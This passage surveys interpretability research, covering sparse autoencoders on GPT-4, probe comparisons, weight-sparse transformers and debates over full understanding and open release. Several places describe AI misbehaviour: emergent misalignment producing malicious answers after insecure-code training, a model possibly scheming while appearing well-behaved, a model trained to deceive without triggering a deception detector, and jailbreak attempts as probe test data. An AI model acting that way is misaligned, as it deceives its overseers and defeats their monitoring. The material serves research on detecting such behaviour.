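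Some of the obstacles were numerical. The Adam optimiser divides each adjustment by the typical size of recent gradients plus a tiny constant, ε, which prevents division by zero. Averaging over a very large batch can make the gradients so small that ε is no longer negligible, and the optimiser then takes steps that are too short. The team had to lower ε to less than a billionth. For GPT-4, it also had to cap unusually large gradients, which it had not needed to do for GPT-2.

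### What the scaling laws predict

Gao and his colleagues trained autoencoders of many sizes to find out what a larger dictionary buys. They measured error as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation, so 1 is useless and 0 is perfect. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in the peer-reviewed version of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, plot the lowest error they could reach with a given amount of computing power. The fitted curve for GPT-4 is

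error = 0.09 + 0.056 C^(−0.084),

where *C* is the compute as a fraction of what OpenAI spent on pretraining GPT-4. Ten times the compute reduces the second term by about 18%, and halving it takes nearly 4,000 times as much.

The team was not entirely happy with this curve. People who train a language model want its predictions, and can stop whenever the loss is low enough for the money. People who train a sparse autoencoder want the latents, and the reconstruction is only a means of getting them. A bigger dictionary also has an easier task, because the choice of which latents to activate can convey more information. So the team also trained autoencoders until they stopped improving, and fitted a formula to the final error as a function of both the number of latents, *n*, and the number active at once, *k*. For two values of *k*, it works out as

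k = 32: error = 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.20

k = 128: error = 2.14 n^(−0.221) + 0.18

| Latents | Error, *k* = 32 | Error, *k* = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 16.8 million (extrapolated) | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The last row surprised the researchers, who had expected the error to fall towards zero because a large enough dictionary could in principle reproduce every activation perfectly. Alec Radford suggested adding a constant to the fitted curve, which improved the fit a great deal. The team's best guess is that activations contain some unstructured noise, which a dictionary can hardly compress. When they trained autoencoders on pure random noise, the error fell as the autoencoders got larger, but extremely slowly.

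The table also shows why Gao advised people in a forum comment to always judge error and sparsity together. An autoencoder with 131,072 latents has an error of 0.42 with 32 active per token and 0.34 with 128. The method is the same, and the error is lower because four times as many latents are active. A new method is an improvement only if it lowers the whole curve of error against sparsity, called the frontier. Gao wrote that he had found it very easy to misjudge a run when one number improved and the other got worse.

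Even the frontier between reconstruction accuracy and sparsity can be misleading. An autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary and *k* set to 1 could be perfectly accurate and perfectly sparse by storing a separate latent for every activation it might receive, but researchers would learn nothing from it.

Larger dictionaries also take longer to train. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed before the error stopped falling grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. Doubling the dictionary thus takes about 1.6 times as many tokens, and each token takes twice as much compute to process, so the total compute grows a little over threefold. The team didn't have enough compute to fully train the autoencoder with 16 million latents. Larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error and got worse returns from adding latents, which suggests the method will be harder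 to apply to the strongest models.

### Four ways to judge a dictionary

Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee useful latents, so Gao and his colleagues looked for other tests. The simplest, which Cunningham's group had also used, is to replace one layer's activations with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Earlier papers had reported the result as a percentage, where 100% is the original model's loss and 0% is the loss when those activations are all set to zero. The GPT-4 autoencoder scores 98.2% on this scale.

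Setting the activations to zero damages a model so badly that almost any autoencoder looks good by comparison. If the normal loss is 2 and the damaged model's is 12, an autoencoder that raises the loss to 2.2 scores 98%, yet a difference of 0.2 may represent a large part of what the model learned in training. Gao's team preferred to measure how much pretraining compute would produce a model with the same loss. Passing one layer's activations through the autoencoder raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute.

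Arthur Conmy, who worked on DeepMind's gated autoencoder, thought this kind of measure was useful but resource-intensive, because it requires knowing how well smaller language models perform. OpenAI was unusually well placed to use it because it had a series of smaller models with GPT-4's design.

The size of the reconstruction error may not be the only reason for the damage. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* reports that replacing activations with their reconstructions disturbed a model's predictions two to four and a half times as much as a baseline change of the same size. Shrinkage did not explain the difference. If this holds for GPT-4, the part of the activation missing from the reconstruction affects predictions more than its size suggests.

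The second test checks whether the dictionary contains concepts that researchers expect to find. Gao designed it using 61 sets of texts with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a passage is in French, whether a person is a journalist, or whether a review is positive. For each set, the test finds the single latent that best predicts the label. TopK latents did better than ordinary ones, and both did much better than individual dimensions of the residual stream. Scores for the GPT-4 autoencoders rose during training, even though they were not trained on the labels. Anthropic's researchers considered the approach principled but were unsure which labels should correspond to single latents, and Gao's team called the results noisy.

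The third test concerns explanations. It corrects a flaw in the neuron project Gao had worked on a year earlier, whose scoring method favoured explanations that were too broad. One feature responded to "stop" only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every "stop" still got a high score. A good explanation needs both recall, covering the cases where the latent is active, and precision, leaving out the others. Measuring precision with GPT-4 took too much compute, so the team used Neuron to Graph, a program that needs less. For each latent, it finds the shortest pieces of text that still produce at least half the original response, then checks which words in them can be replaced by anything.

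The program's explanations of TopK latents had over one and a half times the recall of its explanations of ordinary latents, but slightly lower precision. Explanations were easier to find when the dictionary had more latents and fewer were active at once. The team then ran GPT-2 using latent activations predicted from the explanations alone in place of the real ones. At best, the model did somewhat better than a program that guesses each token from the one before, which left most of what the autoencoder had captured unexplained.

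The fourth test removes one latent at a time and counts how many of the model's predictions change. If *d* stands for the changes in the scores of all possible next tokens, the effective number affected is

(Σ|d|)² / Σd².

If removing a latent shifts *m* scores by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged, this measure equals *m*. For GPT-2, removing a latent affected 10–14% of the scores, compared with 60% for an ordinary dimension of the residual stream. The latents are clearly more specific, but 10% of GPT-2's vocabulary is still about 5,000 tokens.

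All four measures generally improved with the size of the dictionary. Raising *k* to activate more latents made them harder to explain by patterns of words, but improved results on the concept and removal tests up to a point. When *k* came close to the number of dimensions, the autoencoder switched to using many latents almost all the time, and these trends no longer held. Gao admitted on the forum that the team did not really know how to choose *k* for the best interpretability.

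The paper reports that many of the GPT-4 latents respond to a recognisable concept when they are strongly active but to unrelated text at other times. The autoencoder processed only 64 tokens at once, which may be too few to reveal GPT-4's more interesting behaviour. In OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), Wu, Gao and two co-authors added that they had no good way to check whether an interpretation was correct. They thought that fully mapping a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of latents, and that even a full map would not explain how the model computes or uses those concepts.

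### Who knew how to do this?

Gao did most of the engineering. According to the paper's list of contributions, he wrote the training code, worked on the kernels, sharding and numerical problems, and ran most of the scaling experiments. Dupré la Tour studied shrinkage and trained the autoencoders used for comparison, Henk Tillman worked on explanations, and Jeff Wu handled the removal tests and managed the core researchers.

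Gao's background at EleutherAI seems relevant to this work, although other people there had built the training infrastructure for GPT-NeoX-20B. He may have learned a lot from them, but he had also worked at OpenAI for about two years by then. The evidence does not show where he learned to write a GPU kernel. The sharding method came from Nvidia's Megatron-LM paper, which was public.

In the forum discussion of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, someone asked whether the team had felt confident when it started training at full scale. The team replied that it had been "decently confident". It had already run very extensive small-scale tests, in which TopK consistently beat the alternatives, and had worked out how every relevant setting should change with size.

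The GPT-NeoX-20B team also had only one chance at full size, but it had far less opportunity to prepare and based its learning rate on GPT-3's. Gao's new team could measure a trend instead, and found, for instance, that the highest workable learning rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of latents, so an autoencoder with four times as many latents needs half the rate.

OpenAI already had plenty of people who worked this way. Radford and Wu had co-authored both the GPT-2 paper and the company's 2020 paper on scaling laws, and Rajan Troll advised on optimisation, scaling and systems. To fit scaling laws for autoencoders, the team followed a method that Anthropic's researchers had published in April 2024. In the acknowledgements, the team thanked Cunningham, Logan Riggs and Lee Sharkey for discussions, along with Trenton Bricken and Adly Templeton of Anthropic, so Gao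 had access to ideas from the Discord project without anyone having to change jobs.

EleutherAI's influence is most plausible in evaluation. Its members had learned from the Evaluation Harness to distrust scores, and had once expressed the effect of a scoring method as an equivalent increase in model size. Gao, the harness's first author, later helped replace a flattering score of 98.2% with a figure of 10%, expressed as an equivalent amount of training. The approaches are similar, but researchers who think in scaling laws might well make this kind of comparison anyway, and none of the authors traced it to EleutherAI.

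### What later methods changed

The first item on the team's own list of weaknesses was that TopK uses exactly *k* latents for every token. A comma probably needs fewer than a technical term. JumpReLU autoencoders, which Google DeepMind introduced shortly afterwards, give each latent its own threshold, θ:

z becomes z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise.

Values above the threshold keep their full size, so the function itself causes no shrinkage, and the number of active latents can vary. Learning θ is difficult because a small change in it usually doesn't change the output, so the optimiser again has no slope to follow. DeepMind's researchers used an approximate slope and penalised the number of active latents directly. Gao wrote that this seemed to fix one of the biggest flaws in TopK.

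BatchTopK is a smaller modification that pools the latent activations from a batch of *B* tokens and keeps the *k* × *B* largest, so each token keeps *k* latents on average. Suppose *k* is 2 and the batch has two tokens, one with latent values of 5, 4 and 3 and the other with 1, 0.5 and 0.2. TopK would keep the two largest from each token, while BatchTopK keeps 5, 4 and 3 from the first and only the value 1 from the second. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking so that a token's latents don't depend on the other tokens in the batch.

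Gao's team suggested dividing an autoencoder into specialised parts, as in some language models. Other researchers later designed a system in which a small network sends each activation to one of many small autoencoders. The encoder no longer has to calculate every latent, and the system reaches a lower error than TopK for the same training compute. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) uses the 10% result to show how much reconstructions degrade a language model's performance. It adapts the language model to the autoencoder, rather than changing the autoencoder.

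As a dictionary grows, a general latent may split into several narrow ones, a problem that Matryoshka autoencoders address and none of these other methods does. Gao observed that a dictionary of any single size is likely to divide some concepts too finely and miss others that are too rare, and suspected that the most useful dictionary would combine latents from several sizes. A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the Russian dolls, contains nested dictionaries. For example, the first thousand latents have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first four thousand, and so on, and training minimises the sum of all the errors. The early latents must therefore stay general, because they have to work without the later ones. This usually makes the full dictionary's reconstruction slightly worse, which its developers accept in return for better latents.

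## Did the aim of understanding whole models survive the doubts about sparse autoencoders?

The aim survived, but large sparse autoencoders were no longer the main way to pursue it. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on them and turned to narrower, more practical problems. Leo Gao still wanted to understand whole models, but he changed his method. After helping to train a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4, he began training small models that researchers could interpret without one.

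### A test that autoencoders lost

Better training methods had made dictionaries more accurate, but had not shown that dictionaries made any task possible, or even easier. Monitoring is a good test because there is a simple way to do it without a dictionary. A developer who wants to catch harmful requests can train a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies the activation *x* by learned weights *w* and flags the request if the result is high enough. The developer can instead run *x* through an autoencoder first and train the probe on the latents. This ought to help if some of the latents already represent harmful intent.

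In March 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published a comparison of probes that used sparse autoencoder latents with a linear probe on raw activations. The researchers trained both kinds on labelled messages, then tested them on similar messages and on unfamiliar ones, including attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The linear probe was nearly perfect on both sets. Probes that used a modest number of latents worked on the similar messages but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones, and a single latent was not enough even for the training data. The team concluded that its research should no longer prioritize sparse autoencoders.

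Some of the loss follows from how the method works. An activation is the autoencoder's reconstruction plus a remainder *e*, so apart from a constant, the linear probe's score is

w·x = c₁(w·f₁) + c₂(w·f₂) + … + w·e,

where each *c* is a latent activation and each *f* its direction. A linear probe on the latents can copy every term except the last. If it may use only a few latents, it loses most of the other terms as well. DeepMind's researchers also trained a probe on the reconstruction alone, and it too did worse on unfamiliar messages, so the autoencoder had evidently discarded something useful.

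Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, has also found that latents sometimes do worse than classifiers on raw activations at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data, according to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, the notes to a podcast with two Goodfire staff. The notes give no figures.

There were also doubts about what the latents represent. Autoencoders trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, can do well on some standard measures, so a good average score is weak evidence that a dictionary describes learned computation. Some concepts also don't fit on a single direction. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, includes the example of a rabbit in a vision model. A newer method represents the rabbit with a few dimensions, with the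 ears in one place and the face in another, whereas an autoencoder would use one direction or several unrelated ones.

In *White-box Methods for AI Control*, Nanda talked with Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, about waning enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders and the field's shift from seeking perfect understanding to solving practical problems.

DeepMind's result is narrower than its effect on the field might suggest. It concerned harmful intent, a concept that people can already name and for which they can collect thousands of labelled examples. A probe should do better than an autoencoder under those conditions. An autoencoder needs no labels, which matters more when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for.

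### Finding a persona nobody had labelled

OpenAI published a good example in June 2025. Other researchers had found that further training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. It was hard to explain because the new training data contained nothing about those questions.

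OpenAI's researchers ran an autoencoder on the model's activations before and after the extra training and looked for latents that had become more active. Several seemed to represent characters with bad intentions. The most important, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" latent, had responded to the speech of morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Turning it up made a normal model misbehave, and turning it down made a misaligned one behave better. The latent could also help predict whether a model would become misaligned. The researchers suggested that bad training examples strengthened a character the model had already learned from human writing. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

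A probe for bad code would not have led anyone to this explanation. Once the researchers knew about the persona, they could have trained a probe to detect it, so the dictionary was mainly useful for coming up with the hypothesis. A dictionary can do this even if it misses most of a model's concepts, as long as it contains the relevant one.

Gao was not an author, but two of his earlier collaborators, Tom Dupré la Tour and Dan Mossing, were. So OpenAI was still getting results from sparse autoencoders when Gao turned to other work.

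### Making the weights sparse

Even a perfect dictionary would describe a model's activations without explaining how the model gets from one to the next. Researchers can connect latents into circuits, small parts of a network that carry out an identifiable piece of computation, but the connections between latents still pass through the model's original, tangled weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) objected that such circuits may partly reflect how researchers chose to describe the model. They noted that one earlier method needed thousands of latents and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a behaviour.

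They decided to prevent the tangle instead, by training language models of roughly GPT-2's design on Python code and forcing most of the weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. All six authors worked at OpenAI: Gao, Achyuta Rajaram, Jacob Coxon, Soham Govande, Bowen Baker and Mossing.

A zero weight means that two parts of the network have no direct connection, so spreading a concept out requires more nonzero weights. A neuron that reads a concept from one channel of the residual stream and writes its result to another needs two. If the concept and the result were each spread over ten channels, it would need twenty. A model with few nonzero weights should therefore tend to keep each concept in one place.

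The training method resembles the TopK rule from Gao's autoencoders, applied to weights instead of latents. After each step, the software keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. Starting at the final sparsity would be too harsh, so the model begins dense and loses weights gradually over the first half of training. The team also limited activations, though less severely, to one in four. They added one dense table that records which token usually follows which, so that the sparse part would not have to use its few weights to memorise common pairs.

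The team mentions in an appendix to the paper that a bug made some of the weights become sparse much more abruptly than intended. Fixing it made the models very slightly worse, so they left it in. The GPT-NeoX-20B team had similarly reported its extra layer norm.

### Cutting out a circuit

The team wrote 20 simple tasks to find out whether the models were easier to understand. In each, the model chooses between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark. The team then removed as much of the model as they could without ruining its performance on the task.

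They gave each node (a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream) a learned number τ. If τ is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise the software fixes it at its average value. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the τ values, to minimise

task loss + λ × (number of nodes kept),

where λ sets how strongly to favour small circuits. Switching a node on or off gives the optimiser no slope to follow, so the team used the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve as a stand-in. They kept cutting until the loss reached 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

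Fixing a node at its average is called mean ablation. Gao and colleagues averaged over the whole pretraining data. If they had averaged over the quotation-mark examples alone, a removed node's fixed value could still have carried the information that the model was inside a string in a line of Python, since that is true of every example. They also ran the reverse test, removing only the circuit and leaving everything else intact, and performance on the task collapsed.

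Averaged over the tasks, circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models with the same pretraining loss. Edges are the non-zero weights that connect nodes.

The simplest circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and is positive for either kind. Another classifies them and is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the model, an attention step copies the classifier's value to the end of the string.

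Attention gives every earlier token a weight, using a query from the current token and a key from each earlier one, and adds up the tokens' values in proportion to those weights. Here the detector supplies the key and the classifier supplies the value. Suppose the text has 20 tokens and the query multiplied by the key comes to 5 for the opening mark and 0 for the other 19. The opening mark then gets a weight of

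e⁵ / (e⁵ + 19) ≈ 0.89.

If the classifier is +1 for a double quotation mark, −1 for a single one and 0 elsewhere, the result is 0.89 or −0.89, and the model uses the sign to choose the closing mark. These numbers are illustrative, but the steps are the ones the researchers found.

### An explanation that predicted a mistake

A second circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. One attention step averages the value of an opening-bracket detector over the text so far. A second attention step compares the average with a threshold, and if it is high enough, the model closes two lists.

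Averaging is a poor way to count because the result also depends on the length of the text. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate them. But if a longer nested list brings the text to 40 tokens, two brackets average only 0.05, and the model should misclassify the list as flat. The team tested the complete model, with nothing removed, on long lists, and it made this mistake. An unmatched bracket in a comment could also cause it to misclassify a flat list as nested.

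The long-list trick also worked on dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they had learned a similar method. These results are some of the best evidence in the paper, because a description made up to fit the circuit might not have predicted how the whole model would behave on new text.

The third circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. One attention step copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type. When the name appears again, another step uses the name to find that place and copy the type back.

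The researchers found these circuits because they already knew which task to study. They would rather be able to read a circuit directly from the weights, as an engineer reads a wiring diagram. How feasible this is depends partly on how many edges connect a circuit's main parts to the rest of the model:

| Circuit | Edges to the rest of the model | Could it be found without a task? |
|---|---|---|
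| Closing quotation marks | 41, of which the task uses 9 | The team was optimistic |
| Counting nested brackets | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out of the explanation | Probably difficult |
| Tracking a variable's type | 100 | Possibly difficult |

The team chose these three because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day, including removing leftover nodes by hand. In more complicated circuits, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Only some nodes in the quotation-mark circuit kept the same meaning throughout the pretraining data.

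A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that researchers could explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights one by one, far more than in dense models. The dense models included EleutherAI's Pythia-70M, which Cunningham's group had studied with autoencoders in 2023.

### The price of a readable model

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. One reason is that the optimiser still keeps a gradient and running averages for every weight, including the zeros, so a sparse model takes up as much memory during training as a dense one with the same number of weights. Specialised software could reduce the waste, but Gao and his co-authors did not expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones. They ruled out using the method to train a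 readable frontier model or to explain an existing one completely.

In their small models, setting more weights to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model without adding non-zero weights improved both. The team could not extend this beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. Training on more text improved predictions but usually made the circuits larger.

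Their best hope for existing models is what they call bridges. They train a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with a bridge at every layer that translates each model's activations into the other's. A bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, but its latents are part of the sparse model's computation, so researchers can trace how one leads to the next.

In one experiment, the team gave a small dense model a string that began with a double quotation mark. They set the classifier channel in the sparse model to the value it would have had for a single mark, then sent the change across the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, also worked but had a weaker effect. Both experiments used models with only four layers.

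The team suggested bridging a frontier model only on a narrow range of text, such as cases of deception or refusal. This would take fewer resources but would not explain the whole model. For that larger goal, the team proposed building readable models up to the level of GPT-3, hoping that the same patterns recur in stronger ones. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the project "a very ambitious bet" and says that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

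### Is full understanding worth aiming for?

Gao defended the aim in a December 2025 forum post, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The first of his two main reasons for wanting to understand networks fully, even though cruder methods bring results sooner, was that behaviour is often ambiguous. A model that behaves well might be well aligned, or it might be scheming and waiting for a better opportunity. Gao compared studying behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which yields a little information with each attempt and can mislead. He compared full understanding to using a proper debugger, which shows the program's state directly and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once.

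His second reason was that future AI systems will probably differ a great deal from current ones. Researchers have a better chance of telling when an alignment method will stop working if they know why it works, rather than only that it has worked so far.

Nanda's team at DeepMind proposed the opposing approach the same month. The team wanted to start from a specific problem that matters for safety, find a task where they could measure progress, and try the simplest method first. If reading a model's written reasoning or training a linear probe solves the problem, researchers don't need to reverse-engineer the network. The team's experience with autoencoders had made them wary of judging a technique by how much insight it seemed to offer.

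The two camps were on good terms. Nanda commented on a draft of Gao's post, and Gao and his co-authors had thanked Nanda in the sparse models paper.

They agreed that measurement was needed but disagreed about what to measure. Gao argued that his programme had good tests of its own. One test replaces a model's activations with values predicted from written explanations and checks whether the model performs worse. Another, causal scrubbing, swaps activations between texts that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. Causal scrubbing is stricter than mean ablation because the explanation has to account for everything that affects the result.

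According to Gao, every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests anyone can devise, so researchers have to use weaker tests and make them stricter over time. This supports his claim that progress can be measured, but it also shows how far off full understanding is. Gao acknowledged an awkward incentive, since a researcher who adopts a stricter test will get results that look less impressive.

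He cited the Alice and Bob task, which Cunningham's group had also used, as a sign of progress. In 2022 researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, to explain how GPT-2 did the task. Gao's team could explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is tilted in the new method's favour, because Gao's team trained models to be readable, while the 2022 team had to take GPT-2 as it was. Gao acknowledged this in a footnote, but guessed that the method could be extended to existing models.

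One critic in the comments questioned whether the goal made sense. If full understanding means being able to answer any question about an AI system, no human can hold that much detail. If it means being able to work out any particular answer given enough time, a person would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that might make the answer wrong. If it only means getting more reliable answers than other methods give, the critic saw little reason to call it ambitious.

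The critic had also lost some optimism for practical reasons. One was self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate for a part that researchers have removed, making it look less important than it was. Another was that some attention heads push against the correct answer. The critic still liked most of the research Gao had described, wanted it to continue, and thought it more likely than other approaches to apply to very different AI systems in future.

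Another commenter gave a stronger argument for Gao's side. Suppose developers find an internal sign of deception and train a model until the sign disappears. They may have removed the deception, or taught the model to deceive without leaving a sign. The more they rely on a detector, the more they encourage the second outcome. Someone who understood the mechanism could, in principle, tell which had happened and correct the cause.

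A mathematician asked whether a network might have a good explanation for each small region of its data but no single explanation for all the regions together. Gao's circuits don't rule this out, because his team found each one on a narrow task and was less confident about what the same nodes did outside that task.

Gao conceded that full understanding might be impossible but argued that the potential benefit justified trying. In the comments he added that the post was his personal opinion and not necessarily that of OpenAI's interpretability team. OpenAI's announcement of the sparse models had been more cautious. It described reading models' written reasoning as immediately useful but likely to become less reliable, and mechanistic interpretability as less useful so far but potentially more complete.

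### Were the neurons readable all along?

Gao had assumed that dense networks are tangled. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had started OpenAI's neuron-explanation project in 2023 and now worked for Goodfire, disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argued that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition, the theory that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons to save space. If he is right, there is much less to untangle, and researchers can study neurons directly.

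Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. For years researchers cited it as an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata re-examined it and concluded that it detects a V shape, an explanation that predicts which other images will activate it. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

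Other neurons come to respond to a wider range of text during training, a process Cammarata calls recursive generalisation. One responded first to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another seemed to respond to "pr", strings of web code and some Bengali. When he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

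He blamed much of the remaining confusion on the design of InceptionV1, in which almost none of the last layer's neurons were interpretable. After adding improvements that later became standard, without changing the model's size or training data, he put the share of interpretable neurons at 99–100%. Like Gao, he made a network easier to interpret by changing how it was built, but developers had already adopted the changes he used because they made networks learn better.

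His figures for language models are preliminary:

| Model | Neurons examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, in 2023 | All 307,200 | 1.7% interpretable |
| GPT-2 XL, in 2026 | Random sample of 500 | About 70% have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, in 2026 | Preliminary audit | About 90% have one main job, 7% have two, and 2–4% remain unexplained |

The Qwen figures count "poles", the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation, rather than whole neurons.

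With a random sample of 500, chance should move the 70% by only about four points either way. The definition is a bigger problem. In 2023 a neuron counted if an automatic explanation predicted its activations well. In 2026 it counted if it had one main meaning, possibly with related offshoots. Under that rule, the "iy" neuron has one meaning, while a stricter judge might give it two or three. As Mowshowitz noted, the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable, and they also come from two different models.

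Nanda made a similar objection. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought Cammarata defined "a single meaning" too loosely, and several of the examples still seemed to him to have more than one.

He also worried that explanations of single neurons would be incomplete, Hindustan Times reports. A neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but form part of a dangerous plan when active together with a neuron for socks. A million neurons form about 500 billion pairs, so even a correct label for each neuron would leave most combinations unexamined. Cammarata expects individual neurons to become easier to interpret as work goes on, since each one that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing.

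Others were harsher. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. It also reports that Jacob Hilton, who worked with Gao on reward models and is now at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model. Gao's reaction is known only second-hand, from the post that listed him among researchers who thought the work was fine.

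One of the tests Gao had proposed a year earlier would help settle the matter. If 90% of a model's neurons have simple meanings, someone could write those meanings down, predict the activations from them, and run the model on the predictions. A large drop in performance would show that the descriptions leave out something important. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and a technical companion paper is still to come.

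### What this leaves for large dictionaries

The case for ever larger dictionaries depended on two assumptions: that networks store more concepts than they have neurons, and that an autoencoder can recover those concepts well enough to be useful. DeepMind's results weakened the second assumption. Cammarata has challenged the first, objecting that researchers who train autoencoders start with an idea of what the hidden features should be like, design increasingly complicated ways to extract them, and usually ignore the network's own parts.

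Even if he is right about neurons, dictionaries may still be useful in the residual stream, where many layers write to the same channels. Balsam, his colleague at Goodfire, expects no single tool to be best for every part of a model. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam would use something like the newer few-dimensional method for the residual stream, study feed-forward neurons more or less as they are, and break attention weights down into simpler components.

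Large dictionaries now seem unlikely to map everything a model knows. Gao's team estimated in 2024 that a frontier model might need billions or trillions of latents, and Chris Olah of Anthropic has compared the part that researchers may never be able to observe to dark matter, according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*. Large dictionaries have a better record of finding unexpected causes, such as the toxic persona, and they don't have to be complete to be useful.

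Of the alumni, only Gao has published a clear view on any of this. Hoagy Cunningham co-wrote Anthropic's two main 2025 papers on circuit tracing, which kept large dictionaries and connected their latents into circuits inside commercial models. Gao counted that work as part of the same ambitious programme, but said it gave up some rigour to handle frontier models. His own team made the opposite choice. Cunningham was one of 27 authors on each paper, so his authorship is weak evidence of which choice he prefers.

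## What happened to the preference for open release inside closed labs?

Gao and Cunningham both joined labs that publish research on their strongest models but keep the models private. OpenAI has released code and weights from several of Gao's projects, but only for small models. Anthropic let outsiders browse the latents of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Cunningham had worked on, without releasing any weights. The largest open releases of sparse autoencoders came from Google DeepMind, where neither worked.

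### What EleutherAI believed about release

Connor Leahy has often explained that EleutherAI, at least while he led it, never wanted to release everything. It released particular things, such as language models of a certain size, in particular situations and for particular reasons. It would not release anything that advanced state-of-the-art capabilities, and it delayed or withheld some discoveries because it considered them dangerous. Leahy therefore denied that Conjecture's stricter policy meant he had changed his mind. A company could enforce security measures that a community of volunteers could not.

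GPT-NeoX-20B easily met Leahy's condition, since GPT-3 was almost nine times as large and nearly two years old. But the condition permits open release only by organisations that are behind, so a frontier lab would have to keep its best model private. Someone who shared Leahy's view could move from EleutherAI to OpenAI without changing their mind about release. Such a move is harder to reconcile with Nora Belrose's broader defence of openness.

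Leahy's approach also requires somebody to judge in advance what a release will make possible. According to EleutherAI, OpenAI got this wrong in July 2021. It released image generators that it considered acceptable because they could only produce the kinds of objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Six days later Katherine Crowson combined them with CLIP, a model OpenAI had also released, which scores how well a picture matches a caption. The combination could generate pictures from any text, which neither the generators nor CLIP could do alone.

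A developer cannot recall weights after releasing them, and anyone who has them can train away the model's refusals. EleutherAI now lists among its current projects safeguards that survive further training by people who download open models.

Publishing interpretability results could speed up AI development, because researchers who understand how a network does something may also see how to make it do it better. Some supporters of interpretability research think that such findings should stay private for this reason. But secrecy keeps outsiders from building on the results, and a young field needs newcomers. One possible compromise is a network of researchers at different organisations who share findings with one another and promise not to use them to build stronger models.

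This argument is fairly weak now because interpretability has produced little that would help anyone build a stronger model. Gao's weight-sparse models, for example, are far less efficient than ordinary ones. The argument would get stronger if the field succeeded, because researchers who understood networks well enough to make them safe would probably have found ways to improve them first.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave away

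OpenAI was releasing weaker models before it hired anyone from EleutherAI. It published GPT-2's weights in 2019, and its interpretability researchers later used GPT-2 for much of what they shared. *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small*, a page on the latent-browsing website Neuronpedia, dates one set of OpenAI's autoencoders to December 2023.

The following March, the Superalignment team released Transformer Debugger, a program for investigating why a small language model made a particular decision, such as choosing one token over another (InfoQ, *OpenAI Releases Transformer Debugger tool*, 2024). The program finds the neurons, attention heads and latents that contributed to the choice and shows an automatically written explanation of each. The user can then switch off one of these components and see whether the model's answer changes. OpenAI demonstrated this on GPT-2 with the Alice and Bob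 task.

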